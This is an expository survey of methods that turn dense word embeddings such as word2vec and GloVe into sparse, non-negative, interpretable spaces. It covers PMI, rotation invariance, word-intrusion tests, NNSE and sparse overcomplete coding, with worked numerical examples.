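# Turning dense word embeddings into sparse, interpretable, high-dimensional spaces

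## Word vectors, their axes, and the aim of a sparse non-negative space

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. The best-known models, word2vec and GloVe, give every word a few hundred numbers, nearly all of them nonzero. These dense embeddings work well as input to other programs, but a person can't learn anything about cherries from the 47th number in the vector for *cherry*. Since 2012, researchers have developed methods that represent the same words in a larger space, often of about a thousand dimensions, where most of a word's numbers are exactly zero and the rest are positive. The aim is for each dimension to stand for something a person can name, such as mountain terrain or mobile telephony. The methods differ in how many dimensions people can interpret and how much of the original model they preserve.

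### From counts to vectors

Word embeddings rest on the idea that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, credit this idea to the linguist Zellig Harris. The simplest way to use it is to count how often each word in a corpus, a large body of text, appears within a fixed window of a few words on either side of every other word. These counts form a co-occurrence matrix, with a row for each word and a column for each context word. The appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) shows part of such a matrix for Wikipedia, in which *cherry* occurs near *pie* 442 times and near *computer* twice, and *information* occurs near *data* 3,982 times.

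Raw counts mislead, because common words pile up large counts with everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words meet with how often they would meet by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log_2\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

Here $P(w,c)$ is the share of all counted pairs in which word $w$ occurs with context $c$, $P(w)$ is the share that includes $w$, and $P(c)$ is the share that includes $c$. The example in the appendix uses four words and five contexts as if they were the whole language, with 11,716 pairs in total. *Information* with *data* makes up 0.3399 of the pairs, *information* with any context 0.6575, and any word with *data* 0.4842, so the PMI of *information* and *data* is $\log_2(0.3399/(0.6575\times0.4842))=0.0944$. This pair has the largest count in the table but occurs barely more often than expected by chance. *Cherry* and *pie*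 have a PMI of 4.38 with a ninth of that count, and *cherry* and *computer* have a PMI of −6.7, far below chance.

Most users of PMI then replace every negative value with zero, which gives positive pointwise mutual information, $\mathrm{PPMI}(w,c)=\max(\mathrm{PMI}(w,c),0)$. In the toy table, whose contexts are *computer*, *data*, *result*, *pie* and *sugar*, this leaves 11 of the 20 cells at zero. *Cherry* and *strawberry* have positive values only for *pie* and *sugar*, all above 3. *Digital* and *information* have zeros in those two columns, and their associations with the other three contexts are weak, at most 0.28.

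One reason to discard negative PMI values is that they are hard to estimate reliably. Two words that each have a probability of one in a million should occur together by chance with probability $10^{-12}$, and only an enormous corpus could show that they do so less often. Levy and Goldberg also point out that keeping negative values can make the scores inconsistent. A pair that never occurs has a PMI of minus infinity, which people commonly set to 0. If they keep the other negative values, a pair of frequent words that occurred together once scores lower than a pair that never did. Setting all negative values to 0 removes this inconsistency but also loses information. *Why So Down?* (2019) calls it unclear what is lost, though Levy and Goldberg give one example: verbs have a strong negative association with a preceding determiner such as *the*, which is useful information about grammar.

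The program word2vec never builds this table. In the skip-gram model of Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, each word has two vectors, $v_w$ for its role as a word and $u_w$ for its role as a context. For every pair $(w,c)$ in the corpus, training with "negative sampling" increases

$$\log\sigma(u_c\cdot v_w)+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}_{c_i}\big[\log\sigma(-u_{c_i}\cdot v_w)\big],\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

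where the $c_i$ are $k$ words drawn at random. The dot product $u\cdot v$ (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up) therefore grows for pairs that the corpus contains and shrinks for random pairs.

Levy and Goldberg worked out where this process ends. Take one pair and treat its dot product $x$ as a free number. Write $\#(w,c)$ for the number of times the pair occurs, $\#(w)$ and $\#(c)$ for the counts of its members, and $|D|$ for the number of pairs in the corpus. The real occurrences contribute $\#(w,c)\log\sigma(x)$ to the objective, and the random draws contribute $k\,\frac{\#(w)\#(c)}{|D|}\log\sigma(-x)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

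$$x=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log k$$

which is the PMI of the pair, in natural logarithms, minus a constant. The result assumes enough dimensions to hit every target at once. With a few hundred, word2vec settles on an approximation that fits frequent pairs better than rare ones.

GloVe starts from the counts openly. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, minimise

$$J=\sum_{i,j}f(X_{ij})\big(w_i\cdot\tilde w_j+b_i+\tilde b_j-\log X_{ij}\big)^2$$

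where $X_{ij}$ is the co-occurrence count, $w_i$ and $\tilde w_j$ are the word and context vectors, and $b_i$ and $\tilde b_j$ are adjustments for each word and context. The weight $f$ rises with the count up to 100 and then stays flat. It is zero for a count of zero, so GloVe skips the 75 to 95% of the matrix that is empty. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) accordingly puts GloVe and skip-gram in one family with explicit factorisation of the PMI matrix. In each case a dense embedding is a compressed co-occurrence table, and the compression is severe: Levy and Goldberg's own table for Wikipedia had 189,533 columns.

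### Why a single axis carries no meaning

Compression preserves much of what people want from the table. On its GloVe page, Stanford NLP lists the nearest neighbours of *frog* as *frogs*, *toad*, *litoria* (a genus of frogs) and *leptodactylidae* (a family of frogs). Single dimensions are much harder to interpret. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) picked a few words at random, found the dimensions on which each had its largest absolute values, and listed the other words that were extreme on those dimensions. For *mathematics*, one GloVe dimension gave *robes, tito, aviation, backward, dioceses*, and one word2vec dimension gave *leukemia, enterprises, wingspan, info, booker*.

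The formulas above explain the mess, because they use the vectors only in dot products, which do not depend on where the axes point. For example, if two words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), whose dot product is also 0 × (−0.8) + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The first word has moved from the first axis to the second, and the other word has gained a negative entry. If the context vectors rotate with the word vectors, every term in the word2vec and GloVe objectives keeps its value, so the model fits the corpus exactly as well as before. The training objective therefore gives no reason to prefer any one of the infinitely many possible sets of axes.

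The freedom is in fact larger than rotation. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, write the context vectors as a matrix $U$ and the word vectors as a matrix $V$, and point out that the objectives of word2vec and GloVe depend only on the product $UV$. For any invertible matrix $C$,

$$UV=(UC^{-1})(CV)$$

so $CV$ is as good a solution as $V$. One may, for instance, double the first entry of every word vector and halve the first entry of every context vector. The fit does not change, but the two words above become (2, 0) and (1.2, 0.8), and the cosine of the angle between them, the usual measure of similarity, moves from 0.6 to 0.83. In 300 dimensions the choice of $C$ involves 90,000 free numbers, of which rotations and reflections account for 44,850. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) proves the corresponding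 result for embeddings that take the form of a probability model.

The argument concerns the objective, but training can still make the axes differ from one another. Stanford NLP's GloVe page describes visible bands in plots of the vectors and attributes them to the model's component-by-component multiplication. The bands grow stronger with word frequency, and the page calls a linguistic origin unlikely. Trained axes are therefore not entirely arbitrary, though their differences seem to have little to do with meaning. Carrington and colleagues fix the axes with conditions on $U$ and $V$ that leave exactly one solution, but they chose those conditions for mathematical convenience, and the conditions do not favour axes that a person could name.

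### Many dimensions, few active, none negative

To make the axes matter, a method needs a criterion whose value changes when the axes are rotated. Sparsity and non-negativity can both change under rotation. The vector (1, 0) has one active dimension, meaning one non-zero entry, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has two. Rotating (0.6, 0.8) by 90 degrees gives it a negative entry. Reordering the axes changes neither property, but this is harmless because a dimension about fruit keeps that meaning at any position in the list.

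Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024), in *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, find three properties in most interpretable embeddings and trace the combination to non-negative sparse embedding, a 2012 method that factorises co-occurrence statistics. First, the space has many dimensions, because a few hundred are too few to give each topic in a large vocabulary its own dimension. Second, the vectors are sparse, because a dimension that stands for one topic should have non-zero values only for words that belong to that topic. Third, the values are non-negative, because listing everything a word is unrelated to wastes storage and, according to the psycholinguistic evidence they cite, mental effort.

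Subramanian and colleagues give a psychological argument for sparse, non-negative vectors. When people in feature-norming studies list the properties of a thing, they name a few characteristic ones, with limited overlap between different things, and leave out what the thing lacks. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its erratic weather and large bridges, but would be unlikely to mention that it lacks the Statue of Liberty. Levy and Goldberg make the same observation about pairs of words. People can easily think of a pair that goes together, such as *Canada* and *snow*, but find it much harder to think of one that does not, such as *Canada* and *desert*.

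This evidence is about how people describe things, and it applies to word vectors only by analogy. It supports a short list of positive properties as a sensible format for readers, but an algorithm constrained to that format may not find properties that people recognise. The field therefore needs tests with human subjects.

The PPMI table already has all three properties, and each of its dimensions is labelled with the context word at the head of the column. But these labels are too narrow. In the toy table, *cherry* and *strawberry* resemble each other through two unconnected columns, *pie* and *sugar*, and no column stands for sweet food in general. One-hot vectors have even narrower dimensions, since each vector has a single 1 in a position reserved for one word. Nguyen, Sai and Nguyen (2026) note in *Tracing the Evolution of Word Embedding Techniques in Natural Language Processing* that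 this makes every pair of distinct words equally distant. A useful sparse space has to lie between these two representations and the dense embedding, with dimensions broad enough for many words to share and narrow enough to name.

### Two ways to get there

Direct construction builds the sparse vectors from co-occurrence statistics without first training a dense model, as the 2012 method does. Post-processing transforms only the vectors of a trained embedding. Prouteau and colleagues give the example of a 2015 method that maps 300-dimensional word2vec or GloVe vectors into a space of 500 to 3,000 dimensions. A space with more dimensions than the original vectors is called overcomplete. One could also penalize dense or negative values while training word2vec or GloVe, but Subramanian and colleagues see two advantages in post-processing: the user needs no giant corpus, and the same procedure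 works on vectors from any model.

The second advantage has become more important over time. Word2vec and GloVe give *bank* one vector, whether the text is about rivers or money. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 149 papers on embedding techniques and found that research has since shifted heavily towards models that compute a vector for a word in its context, or for a whole sentence. A post-processing method needs only vectors as input, so researchers can apply it to the output of these models too.

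Post-processing dense vectors and building sparse ones directly both draw on co-occurrence statistics, because word2vec and GloVe themselves compress those statistics. Researchers can measure how far a post-processed vector departs from its original, but a directly built vector has no original, so they can evaluate it only against the co-occurrence matrix or by its performance on a task.

### Testing whether people can read a dimension

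The standard test of interpretability is word intrusion. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, credit it to a 2009 paper by Chang and colleagues, who used it on topic models, statistical models that sort the words of a document collection into themes. Subramanian and colleagues ran it on word vectors as follows:

1. Take one dimension and sort the vocabulary by its values there, highest first.
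2. Keep the top four words.
3. Draw an intruder at random from the words that lie in the bottom half of this dimension and also in the top tenth of at least one other.
4. Mix the intruder in with the four and ask a person which of the five words does not belong.
5. Repeat for many dimensions, and report the share of questions in which people found the intruder.

Anyone can spot *algebra* as the intruder among *villages, hamlet, villagers, village*, but a person can only guess when the other words are *robes, tito, aviation, backward*. The bottom-half rule ensures that the intruder doesn't belong to the dimension. The top-tenth rule excludes words that score low on every dimension, which a person might pick just because they look obscure.

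Random guessing among five words is right 20% of the time. Some versions of the test show five top words and an intruder, which lowers the chance rate to one in six, or 16.7%, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Subramanian and colleagues gave each question to three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and took the majority answer, or picked one of the three answers at random when all of them differed. This procedure does not change the chance rate.

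On this test the original GloVe vectors scored 22.97% and the original word2vec vectors 26.08%. With 300 questions for each model, chance alone moves a score by two or three points, so the GloVe score is hard to distinguish from guessing, and the word2vec score is only a little above it. This fits the rotation argument. However, Klindt and colleagues report that in the 2015 work on post-processing, people found the intruder 57% of the time on the raw embeddings. An arbitrary direction can still have some related words at its far end, since related words lie close together, and scores also depend on the vocabulary and the intruders. It is safest to compare two sets of vectors in the same experiment, and even then the test covers only the top few words of each dimension.

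### Measuring what survives

For faithfulness the basic tool is reconstruction. A post-processing method usually comes with a way back from the sparse code of word $i$ to a vector $\hat x_i$ in the original space, which one can set beside the true vector $x_i$. The reconstruction error is the average squared distance over the $V$ words of the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{RE}=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert^2$$

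Its size depends on the scale of the vectors, so errors from two different models are hard to compare. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) removes the scale by dividing by the total variance of the originals around their mean $\bar x$:

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\sum_i\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert x_i-\bar x\rVert^2}$$

Suppose a method rebuilds the two words from before, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), as (0.9, 0) and (0.6, 0.7). Each squared error is 0.01, so the reconstruction error is 0.01. The mean vector is (0.8, 0.4), and each word lies at a squared distance of 0.2 from it, so the FVU is 0.02/0.4 = 0.05. Multiplying all the vectors by ten raises the reconstruction error to 1 but leaves the FVU at 0.05. The FVU is 0 for a perfect method and 1 for a method that returns the mean vector for every word.

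Low reconstruction error shows that the information is still in the code, but not that the sparse space has the same geometry. Many methods rebuild a vector as a weighted sum of fixed directions, called atoms, with the entries of the sparse code as weights. The dot product of two codes is guaranteed to equal that of their rebuilt vectors only if the atoms all have length one and are at right angles to each other, which is impossible for a thousand atoms in 300 dimensions.

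Sparse, non-negative codes can reconstruct the word vectors perfectly and still lose the similarities between words. This happens if the atoms are the original word vectors and each word's code is a single 1 at its own atom. These codes are as sparse as possible and their FVU is exactly 0, but the codes of any two different words have a dot product of zero, so *frog* is no closer to *toad* than to *aviation*.

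For this reason, researchers also test the sparse vectors directly. Subramanian and colleagues used WS-353, a set of 353 word pairs with human similarity ratings, and measured how closely the pairs' ranking by cosine similarity matched the human ranking before and after the transformation. A drop in agreement suggests that the transformation lost some relations between words. An unchanged score is weaker evidence that it preserved them, because two spaces can match the human ranking equally well on a few hundred pairs and still differ on the rest of the vocabulary. Comparing each word's nearest neighbours in the two spaces is a more direct test.

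## Non-negative sparse embedding (2012): factorising co-occurrence statistics

Before word2vec, a common way to turn a co-occurrence matrix into dense vectors was singular value decomposition (SVD), which replaces the columns with a much smaller number of combinations that account for as much of the variation as possible. In *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) found that the individual dimensions of their SVD vectors were hard to interpret, a problem word2vec and GloVe would later share. The nearest neighbours of *pear* were *mango, plum, cranberry, blueberry* and *melon*, but the top words on the dimension where *pear* had its largest value were *action, records, government, record* and *search*. To address this, Murphy and his colleagues proposed non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE).

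### The corpus and the matrix

Murphy and colleagues took the 40,000 most frequent word forms in a reference corpus of American English and counted two kinds of co-occurrence for them in Clueweb, a large collection of English web pages. For the grammatical counts, they ran a parser (a program that identifies which words in a sentence depend on which) over 16 billion words and made a column for each pairing of a grammatical relation with a partner word. In the row for *coach*, one column counts how often it is the object of *fires* and another how often it is the subject of *hires*. For the topical counts, the columns were 10 million web documents. They dropped the rarest pairs, whose association PMI exaggerates, and converted both tables to PPMI.

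Murphy and colleagues first ran SVD on each of these two tables, kept 1,000 dense dimensions from each, and joined them into a matrix of 35,560 words by 2,000 dimensions as the input to NNSE. They write that NNSE could in principle run on the co-occurrence data itself, but that the compressed matrix is less noisy and takes far less computation. They also left out the singular values, which record how much each SVD dimension contributes to the original table, so NNSE penalises an error on a minor dimension as much as the same error on a major one.

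This "direct" method therefore includes a dense step, so the difference between direct construction and post-processing is one of degree. Later descriptions tend to omit this step. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) contrasts learning "directly from co-occurrence matrices", as in NNSE, with sparse coding of dense embeddings, and Subramanian and colleagues also describe NNSE as a factorisation of the co-occurrence matrix. Klindt and colleagues list its input as SVD, which is accurate for the 2012 experiments. Because word2vec approximately factorises PMI, NNSE is closely related to the method in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), which applies sparse coding to already trained vectors. Unlike that method, Murphy and colleagues made their own dense vectors from a corpus they had chosen, and their sparse space was not overcomplete, with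 at most 1,000 dimensions against 2,000 in the input. The word-graph method of Prouteau and colleagues uses the co-occurrence counts more directly, forming dimensions from groups of co-occurring words.

### The objective

Let $X_i$ be the 2,000 numbers for word $i$, $A_i$ its sparse code with $k$ entries, and $D$ a dictionary whose $k$ rows $D_j$ are the atoms. NNSE looks for the codes and atoms that minimise

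$$\sum_{i}\Big(\lVert X_i-A_iD\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}|A_{ij}|\Big)\qquad\text{subject to } A_{ij}\ge 0,\ \ \lVert D_j\rVert\le 1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total size of each word's code, with a weight $\lambda$ that Murphy and colleagues set to 0.05.

A single atom of length one is enough to show how this penalty produces exact zeros. If $x$ is the dot product of the word's vector with the atom, the best value $a$ minimises $(x-a)^2+\lambda a$, and setting the derivative to zero gives $a=x-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.05$, a word with $x=0.30$ gets the value 0.275. A word with $x=0.02$ would get −0.005, but values can't be negative, so it gets 0. Every association below 0.025 therefore becomes 0, and larger ones shrink by 0.025. With many overlapping atoms, the values also depend on one another, but the penalty still removes the weak ones.

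The limit on the atoms' length keeps the penalty effective. Without it, one could repeatedly halve every code and double every atom, halving the penalty each time without changing the reconstruction. Unlike in the older technique of non-negative sparse coding, the atoms may contain negative numbers. This is necessary because SVD vectors contain negative numbers, which a sum of non-negative atoms with non-negative weights could never reproduce.

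Finding the best codes with the atoms fixed is a convex problem, as is finding the best atoms with the codes fixed, but finding both at once is not. The algorithm therefore alternates between the two until it converges. It may not reach the best possible solution, so two runs may produce different dimensions.

The table gives the outcome for three sizes of the space, along with the scores from the word intrusion test.

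| Dimensions | Active dimensions per word | Zeros | Words per dimension | Intruders found, NNSE | Intruders found, SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.0 | 81.9% | 6,422 | 72% | 44% |
| 300 | 28.8 | 90.4% | 3,419 | 92.33% | 46.33% |
| 1,000 | 51.1 | 94.9% | 1,818 | 85.67% | 27.67% |

The paper reports 99.95% zeros for the largest space, but 51.1 active dimensions out of 1,000 means 94.9% zeros, which is consistent with the number of words per dimension. The codes are sparse, but longer than the human descriptions that inspired them. Murphy and colleagues cite feature-norming studies in which people's combined descriptions of a concrete concept contain about 10 to 20 properties.

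### How readable the dimensions are

Murphy and colleagues used the six-word version of the intrusion test, which has a chance rate of 16.7%. They tested every dimension of the 50- and 300-dimension models and a random 300 dimensions from each 1,000-dimension model, taking the majority answer of three paid workers for each dimension. Klindt and colleagues correctly quote the results for the 300-dimension models as 46.33% for SVD and 92.33% for NNSE.

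One of the test items was *bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet*. The intruder, *quickly*, is the only adverb, so a person could pick it without noticing that the others are parts of a house. The test did not match intruders by part of speech, so some of the success may reflect grammar. But this applies to both models, so it can't explain the 46-point gap between them.

The SVD score is well above chance. Unlike dense embeddings whose axes can be rotated freely, SVD orders its axes by how much variation they account for, and some of the leading ones apparently have a recognisable theme. *A Compositional and Interpretable Semantic Space* (Fyshe, Wehbe and colleagues, 2015) repeated the test on new vectors with 1,000 dimensions, using 100 questions per model. NNSE scored 86.2%, almost the same as in 2012, while SVD fell to 17.6%, about the level of guessing. The NNSE result is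 therefore fairly stable, but the size of its lead depends on which SVD dimensions it is compared with.

Single words are readable too, at least through their largest values. For *motorbike* the five strongest dimensions are, with their weights:

- 0.69: *bike, mtb, bikes, harley, motorcycle*
- 0.35: *canoe, raft, scooter, kayak, skateboard*
- 0.15: *sedan, dealership, dealerships, dealer, convertible*
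- 0.10: *attorney, malpractice, lawyer, attorneys, lawyers*
- 0.08: *earnhardt, speedway, irl, indy, racing*

The fourth presumably comes from web pages about accident claims. These are topics in which motorbikes come up, rather than the kind of properties people list, such as having two wheels. For *pear*, the strongest dimension contains singular fruit names (*raspberry, peach, pear*) and the second contains plural ones (*peaches, apricots, pears*), so a dimension can also combine a topic with a grammatical feature. Murphy and colleagues did not test whether people can make sense of all 50 or so dimensions active for a typical word.

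### Predicting human behaviour and brain activity

Murphy and colleagues tested whether the sparse vectors still reflect how words relate, using five benchmarks of human judgement. In two, a clustering program had to sort nouns into the right categories (82 nouns in 10 classes, and 402 in 21). Two others compared vector similarity with human ratings for 65 and 203 word pairs, and the last was a set of 80 synonym questions from an English exam. SVD and NNSE both outperformed ready-made vectors from three other models, though the team cautions that different settings or a larger corpus might have made those models competitive.

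SVD and NNSE reached similar peak performance at very different sizes. SVD was best at 200 to 300 dimensions, while NNSE was much worse than SVD in small spaces and kept improving as the space grew. Murphy and colleagues conclude that NNSE needs at least 1,000 dimensions to perform well. The best-known figure for NNSE, 92.33% of intruders found, comes from a smaller space. In the larger space they recommend for performance, people found 85.67%.

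The brain test used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks activity through changes in blood oxygen, to record nine people as they thought of properties of 60 everyday things. For each person, Murphy and colleagues fitted a linear model on 58 of the words to predict the activity at each point of the brain from the entries of a word's vector. They then predicted the brain images for the other two words and checked whether the predictions matched the recordings better when paired correctly than when swapped. Guessing would succeed half the time. The peak scores of SVD and NNSE were nearly identical, but Murphy and colleagues note that noise in the brain recordings may limit every model's score.

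Later comparisons also suggest that sparsity reduces accuracy only slightly on this kind of test. *Using Sparse Semantic Embeddings Learned from Multimodal Text and Image Data* (2018) compared eight sparse models with eight dense ones. On a pairwise matching test, a sparse model scored best with fMRI data, and two dense models tied for best with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields of active neurons. On a correlation measure, sparse models came first for both kinds of data. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used fMRI recordings from an earlier study of eight people listening to 200 sentences. They replaced a language model's 2,304-dimensional vectors with about 32,000 sparse features and predicted the responses almost equally well, with an average of 18 features selected for each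 point of the brain. A second set of sparse features did somewhat worse.

Equal scores on small benchmarks are weak evidence that NNSE preserves the information in its SVD input. Murphy and colleagues call NNSE "an alternative coding of the information stored in the SVD model", but they did not report a reconstruction error, which they could have measured against the SVD vectors.

### Adding brain data, phrases and a hierarchy

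Three later papers changed the objective. Fyshe, Talukdar and colleagues (2014), in *Interpretable Semantic Vectors from a Joint Model of Brain- and Text-Based Meaning*, again started from SVD vectors, this time for about 17,000 nouns, and added the term

$$\sum_{i=1}^{60}\lVert Y_i-A_iD'\rVert^2$$

where $Y_i$ is one person's brain recording for word $i$ and $D'$ is a second dictionary. The codes of those 60 words now have to reproduce brain activity as well as text statistics. The joint vectors agreed better than text-only NNSE with people's answers to 218 questions about the words, such as "Can it bend?". In the pairwise matching test on fMRI data from other people they scored on average 6% higher than the best text-only version. The benefit spread beyond the words with recordings: when Fyshe and colleagues trained on 30 of the words and tested on the other 30, the joint vectors kept a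 lead of 7%.

Some details of this work count against plain NNSE. Its scores on the brain test fell as the number of dimensions grew, the opposite of the 2012 result. Fyshe and colleagues suggest that this may be because they used only nouns. With $\lambda=0.05$, four of the 60 test words had no active dimensions, so the researchers lowered the penalty to 0.025. In the resulting joint models with 1,000 dimensions, more than about 25% of the entries in every dimension were non-zero, which implies that an average word had at least 250 active dimensions, compared with 51 in 2012. They ran no intrusion test on these much denser codes. When they factorised brain data alone, using 60 or more dimensions for 60 words, the method gave each word a single dimension of its own, which reproduced the recordings perfectly but predicted nothing about new words.

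The 2015 paper by Fyshe, Wehbe and colleagues concerns phrases. For each phrase $p$ made of an adjective $i$ and a noun $j$, they added

$$\frac{\lambda_c}{2}\Big\lVert A_p-\tfrac12(A_i+A_j)\Big\rVert^2,\qquad\lambda_c=0.5$$

which pulls the code of *military aid* towards the average of the codes of *military* and *aid*. They then predicted the vectors of held-out phrases from their words and ranked about 4,600 candidates by closeness to each prediction. The new method put the right phrase first in 26% of cases. A weighted sum of the SVD vectors managed 20%, and a weighted sum of plain NNSE codes, converted back through the dictionary, only 16%. Here plain NNSE did worse than the vectors it was made from, which suggests that the sparse codes had lost some information that matters for combining words. The added term more than made up for the loss, and the new dimensions stayed readable, with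 88.9% of intruders found.

Readable dimensions also let Fyshe and colleagues diagnose a mistake. People rated *large number* and *great majority* as very similar, but the two phrases shared none of their ten strongest dimensions. The strongest dimension for *great majority* was represented by the words *candidacy, candidate, caucus*, because *majority* often occurs in texts about politics.

Yogatama, Faruqui and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Word Representations with Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, did without SVD. They factorised a PMI table for 180,834 words directly, dropped the non-negativity constraint, and arranged the dimensions in trees of 13, each with a root, four branches and eight leaves. Their penalty on a code $a$ is

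$$\Omega(a)=\sum_i\big\lVert (a_i,\ a_{\text{descendants of }i})\big\rVert_2$$

A leaf counts in three of these terms (its own, its branch's and its root's) and a root in only one, so the penalty favours general dimensions near the root over specific ones. If the penalty sets a whole term to zero, everything below that point in the tree becomes zero too. With 520 dimensions, the codes reached a correlation of 0.66 with human similarity ratings, compared with 0.58 for both word2vec's skip-gram model and sparse coding with the ordinary penalty. GloVe did better on analogies about meaning, such as matching capitals to countries, with 55% correct compared with 41% for the codes. Yogatama and colleagues learned the codes without first building dense embeddings, but the vectors were still nearly dense, with 85% of a word's entries non-zero on average. Some entries were also negative, and the researchers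 did not test whether people could interpret the vectors.

In the supplement to their 2014 version, Yogatama and colleagues also retrained NNSE on their own corpus, and it failed almost completely, with a correlation of 0.05 at 520 dimensions. They mention no SVD step, which may explain the failure, but so may their different contexts and much smaller corpus, 370 million words of news. Ordinary sparse coding did well on the same corpus without SVD. The penalty may also have been too strong for the new data. At 52 dimensions, NNSE got almost no questions right on a five-option sentence-completion test, where guessing would give 20%. A score that far below chance could arise if many words had no active dimensions, as happened to four of the test words in the 2014 brain study.

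## Sparse overcomplete word vectors (2015): sparse coding of trained vectors

By 2015, anyone could download word2vec or GloVe vectors trained on billions of words. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Manaal Faruqui and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used only downloaded vectors as input. They applied sparse coding, which represents each vector as a weighted sum of a few atoms from a shared dictionary. Later papers call the result SPOWV, for sparse overcomplete word vectors.

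### The objective

Let $x_i$ be the trained vector of word $i$, with $L$ numbers, and $a_i$ its new code, with $K$ numbers. $D$ is the dictionary, this time with the $K$ atoms as its columns. Faruqui and colleagues look for the dictionary and codes that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{V}\Big(\lVert x_i-Da_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert a_i\rVert_1\Big)+\tau\lVert D\rVert^2,\qquad \lVert a\rVert_1=\sum_{j=1}^{K}|a_j|$$

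The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values in each code. The third is the sum of the squared dictionary entries, which discourages long atoms. NNSE has the same first two terms but replaces the third with a fixed limit on atom length. Unlike NNSE, the basic version here allows negative values in the codes. $K$ is 10 or 20 times $L$.

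As with NNSE, the problem is hard only because the dictionary and the codes are both unknown. If the dictionary is fixed, each word's code can be found separately, so many processors can work on different words at once. When the codes are fixed instead, each word active on an atom moves it along the word's remaining error, $x_i-Da_i$, in proportion to the word's value on that dimension. An atom active mostly for clothing words therefore moves towards what those words have in common.

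*Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (2019) gives a training schedule for a similar objective, with 300-dimensional vectors and 1,000 atoms. The program takes 100 words at a time, finds their codes in up to 500 steps, and then updates the dictionary once. Training takes 200,000 steps, or two to three hours on one graphics card. Faruqui's team instead updated both the codes and the dictionary with small gradient steps.

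### How the penalty chooses a code

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, the dictionary has three atoms, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and a word has the vector (0.6, 0.8). Because there are more atoms than dimensions, more than one code rebuilds this vector exactly. The code (0.6, 0.8, 0) uses the first two atoms, and (0, 0, 1) uses only the third. Their L1 penalties are proportional to 1.4 and 1, so the penalty favours the second code, which has one active dimension.

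A penalty on squared values would not have this effect. The squares add up to 1 for both codes, but to only 0.5 for the mixture (0.3, 0.4, 0.5), which also rebuilds the vector exactly. A squared penalty therefore favors spreading the weight over all three atoms, while the L1 penalty is 1.2 for the mixture, higher than for the single atom.

The same preference affects which atoms the method learns. In *Non-negative sparse coding*, Hoyer made small images by adding up ten patterns, six single bars and four double bars. A double bar is the sum of two single bars, so a separate atom for it does not reduce reconstruction error. In Hoyer's test, a method that minimised only that error never found all ten patterns. With a sparsity penalty and ten atoms, the method recovered them all, because using one double-bar atom incurs a smaller penalty than using two single-bar atoms. In word vectors, the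 penalty should likewise favour an atom for a combination of features that many words share.

However, the penalty also makes the rebuilt vector less accurate. With $\lambda=0.5$, the best code for the word above is (0, 0, 0.75) rather than (0, 0, 1), because the penalty lowers the entry by $\lambda/2$, as in NNSE. The rebuilt vector is (0.45, 0.6), with a squared error of 0.0625. The smaller code is still better overall because it reduces the penalty by 0.125, which is more than the error it adds.

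The first two entries stay at zero because increasing either one would raise the penalty more than it would reduce the squared error. The remaining error is (0.15, 0.2), so a small increase would reduce the squared error at a rate of 0.3 for the first entry and 0.4 for the second, but would raise the penalty at a rate of 0.5 for either. In general, an entry should be exactly zero when the squared error changes more slowly than $\lambda$ as the entry moves away from zero.

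As with NNSE, long atoms make the penalty easier to avoid, and here only the third term of the objective limits their length. Faruqui's team chose $\tau=10^{-5}$ because it gave atoms close to length one for GloVe, and kept that value for other inputs. *Sparse Coding of Neural Word Embeddings for Multilingual Sequence Labeling* (Berend, 2016) used the same value on different embeddings and got atoms that varied widely in length. They were often orders of magnitude longer than those from a version that capped their length, and the longest were active for the most words. This could make dimensions harder to interpret, since a dimension shared by much of the vocabulary is unlikely to have a single topic. Berend suggests a larger $\tau$ to fix this.

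### Why gradient descent leaves no exact zeros

Gradient descent, the usual way to train such models, repeatedly moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers the objective. It tends to bring unneeded entries close to zero without making them exactly zero. In the earlier example, with a single atom of length one, a word whose dot product with it is 0.02, and $\lambda=0.05$, the best entry is 0. Starting from 0.01 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent gives 0.007, 0.0046, 0.0027, 0.0011 and −0.0001. The penalty pushes a negative entry up, so the next value is 0.0089, and the entry keeps crossing back and forth over zero.

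Langford, Li and Zhang (2008) point out in *Sparse Online Learning via Truncated Gradient* that each update adds two floating-point numbers, and very few pairs of such numbers add up to exactly zero. Rounding small values to zero during training is a poor way to create zeros, since a value may be small only because it has been updated just once so far.

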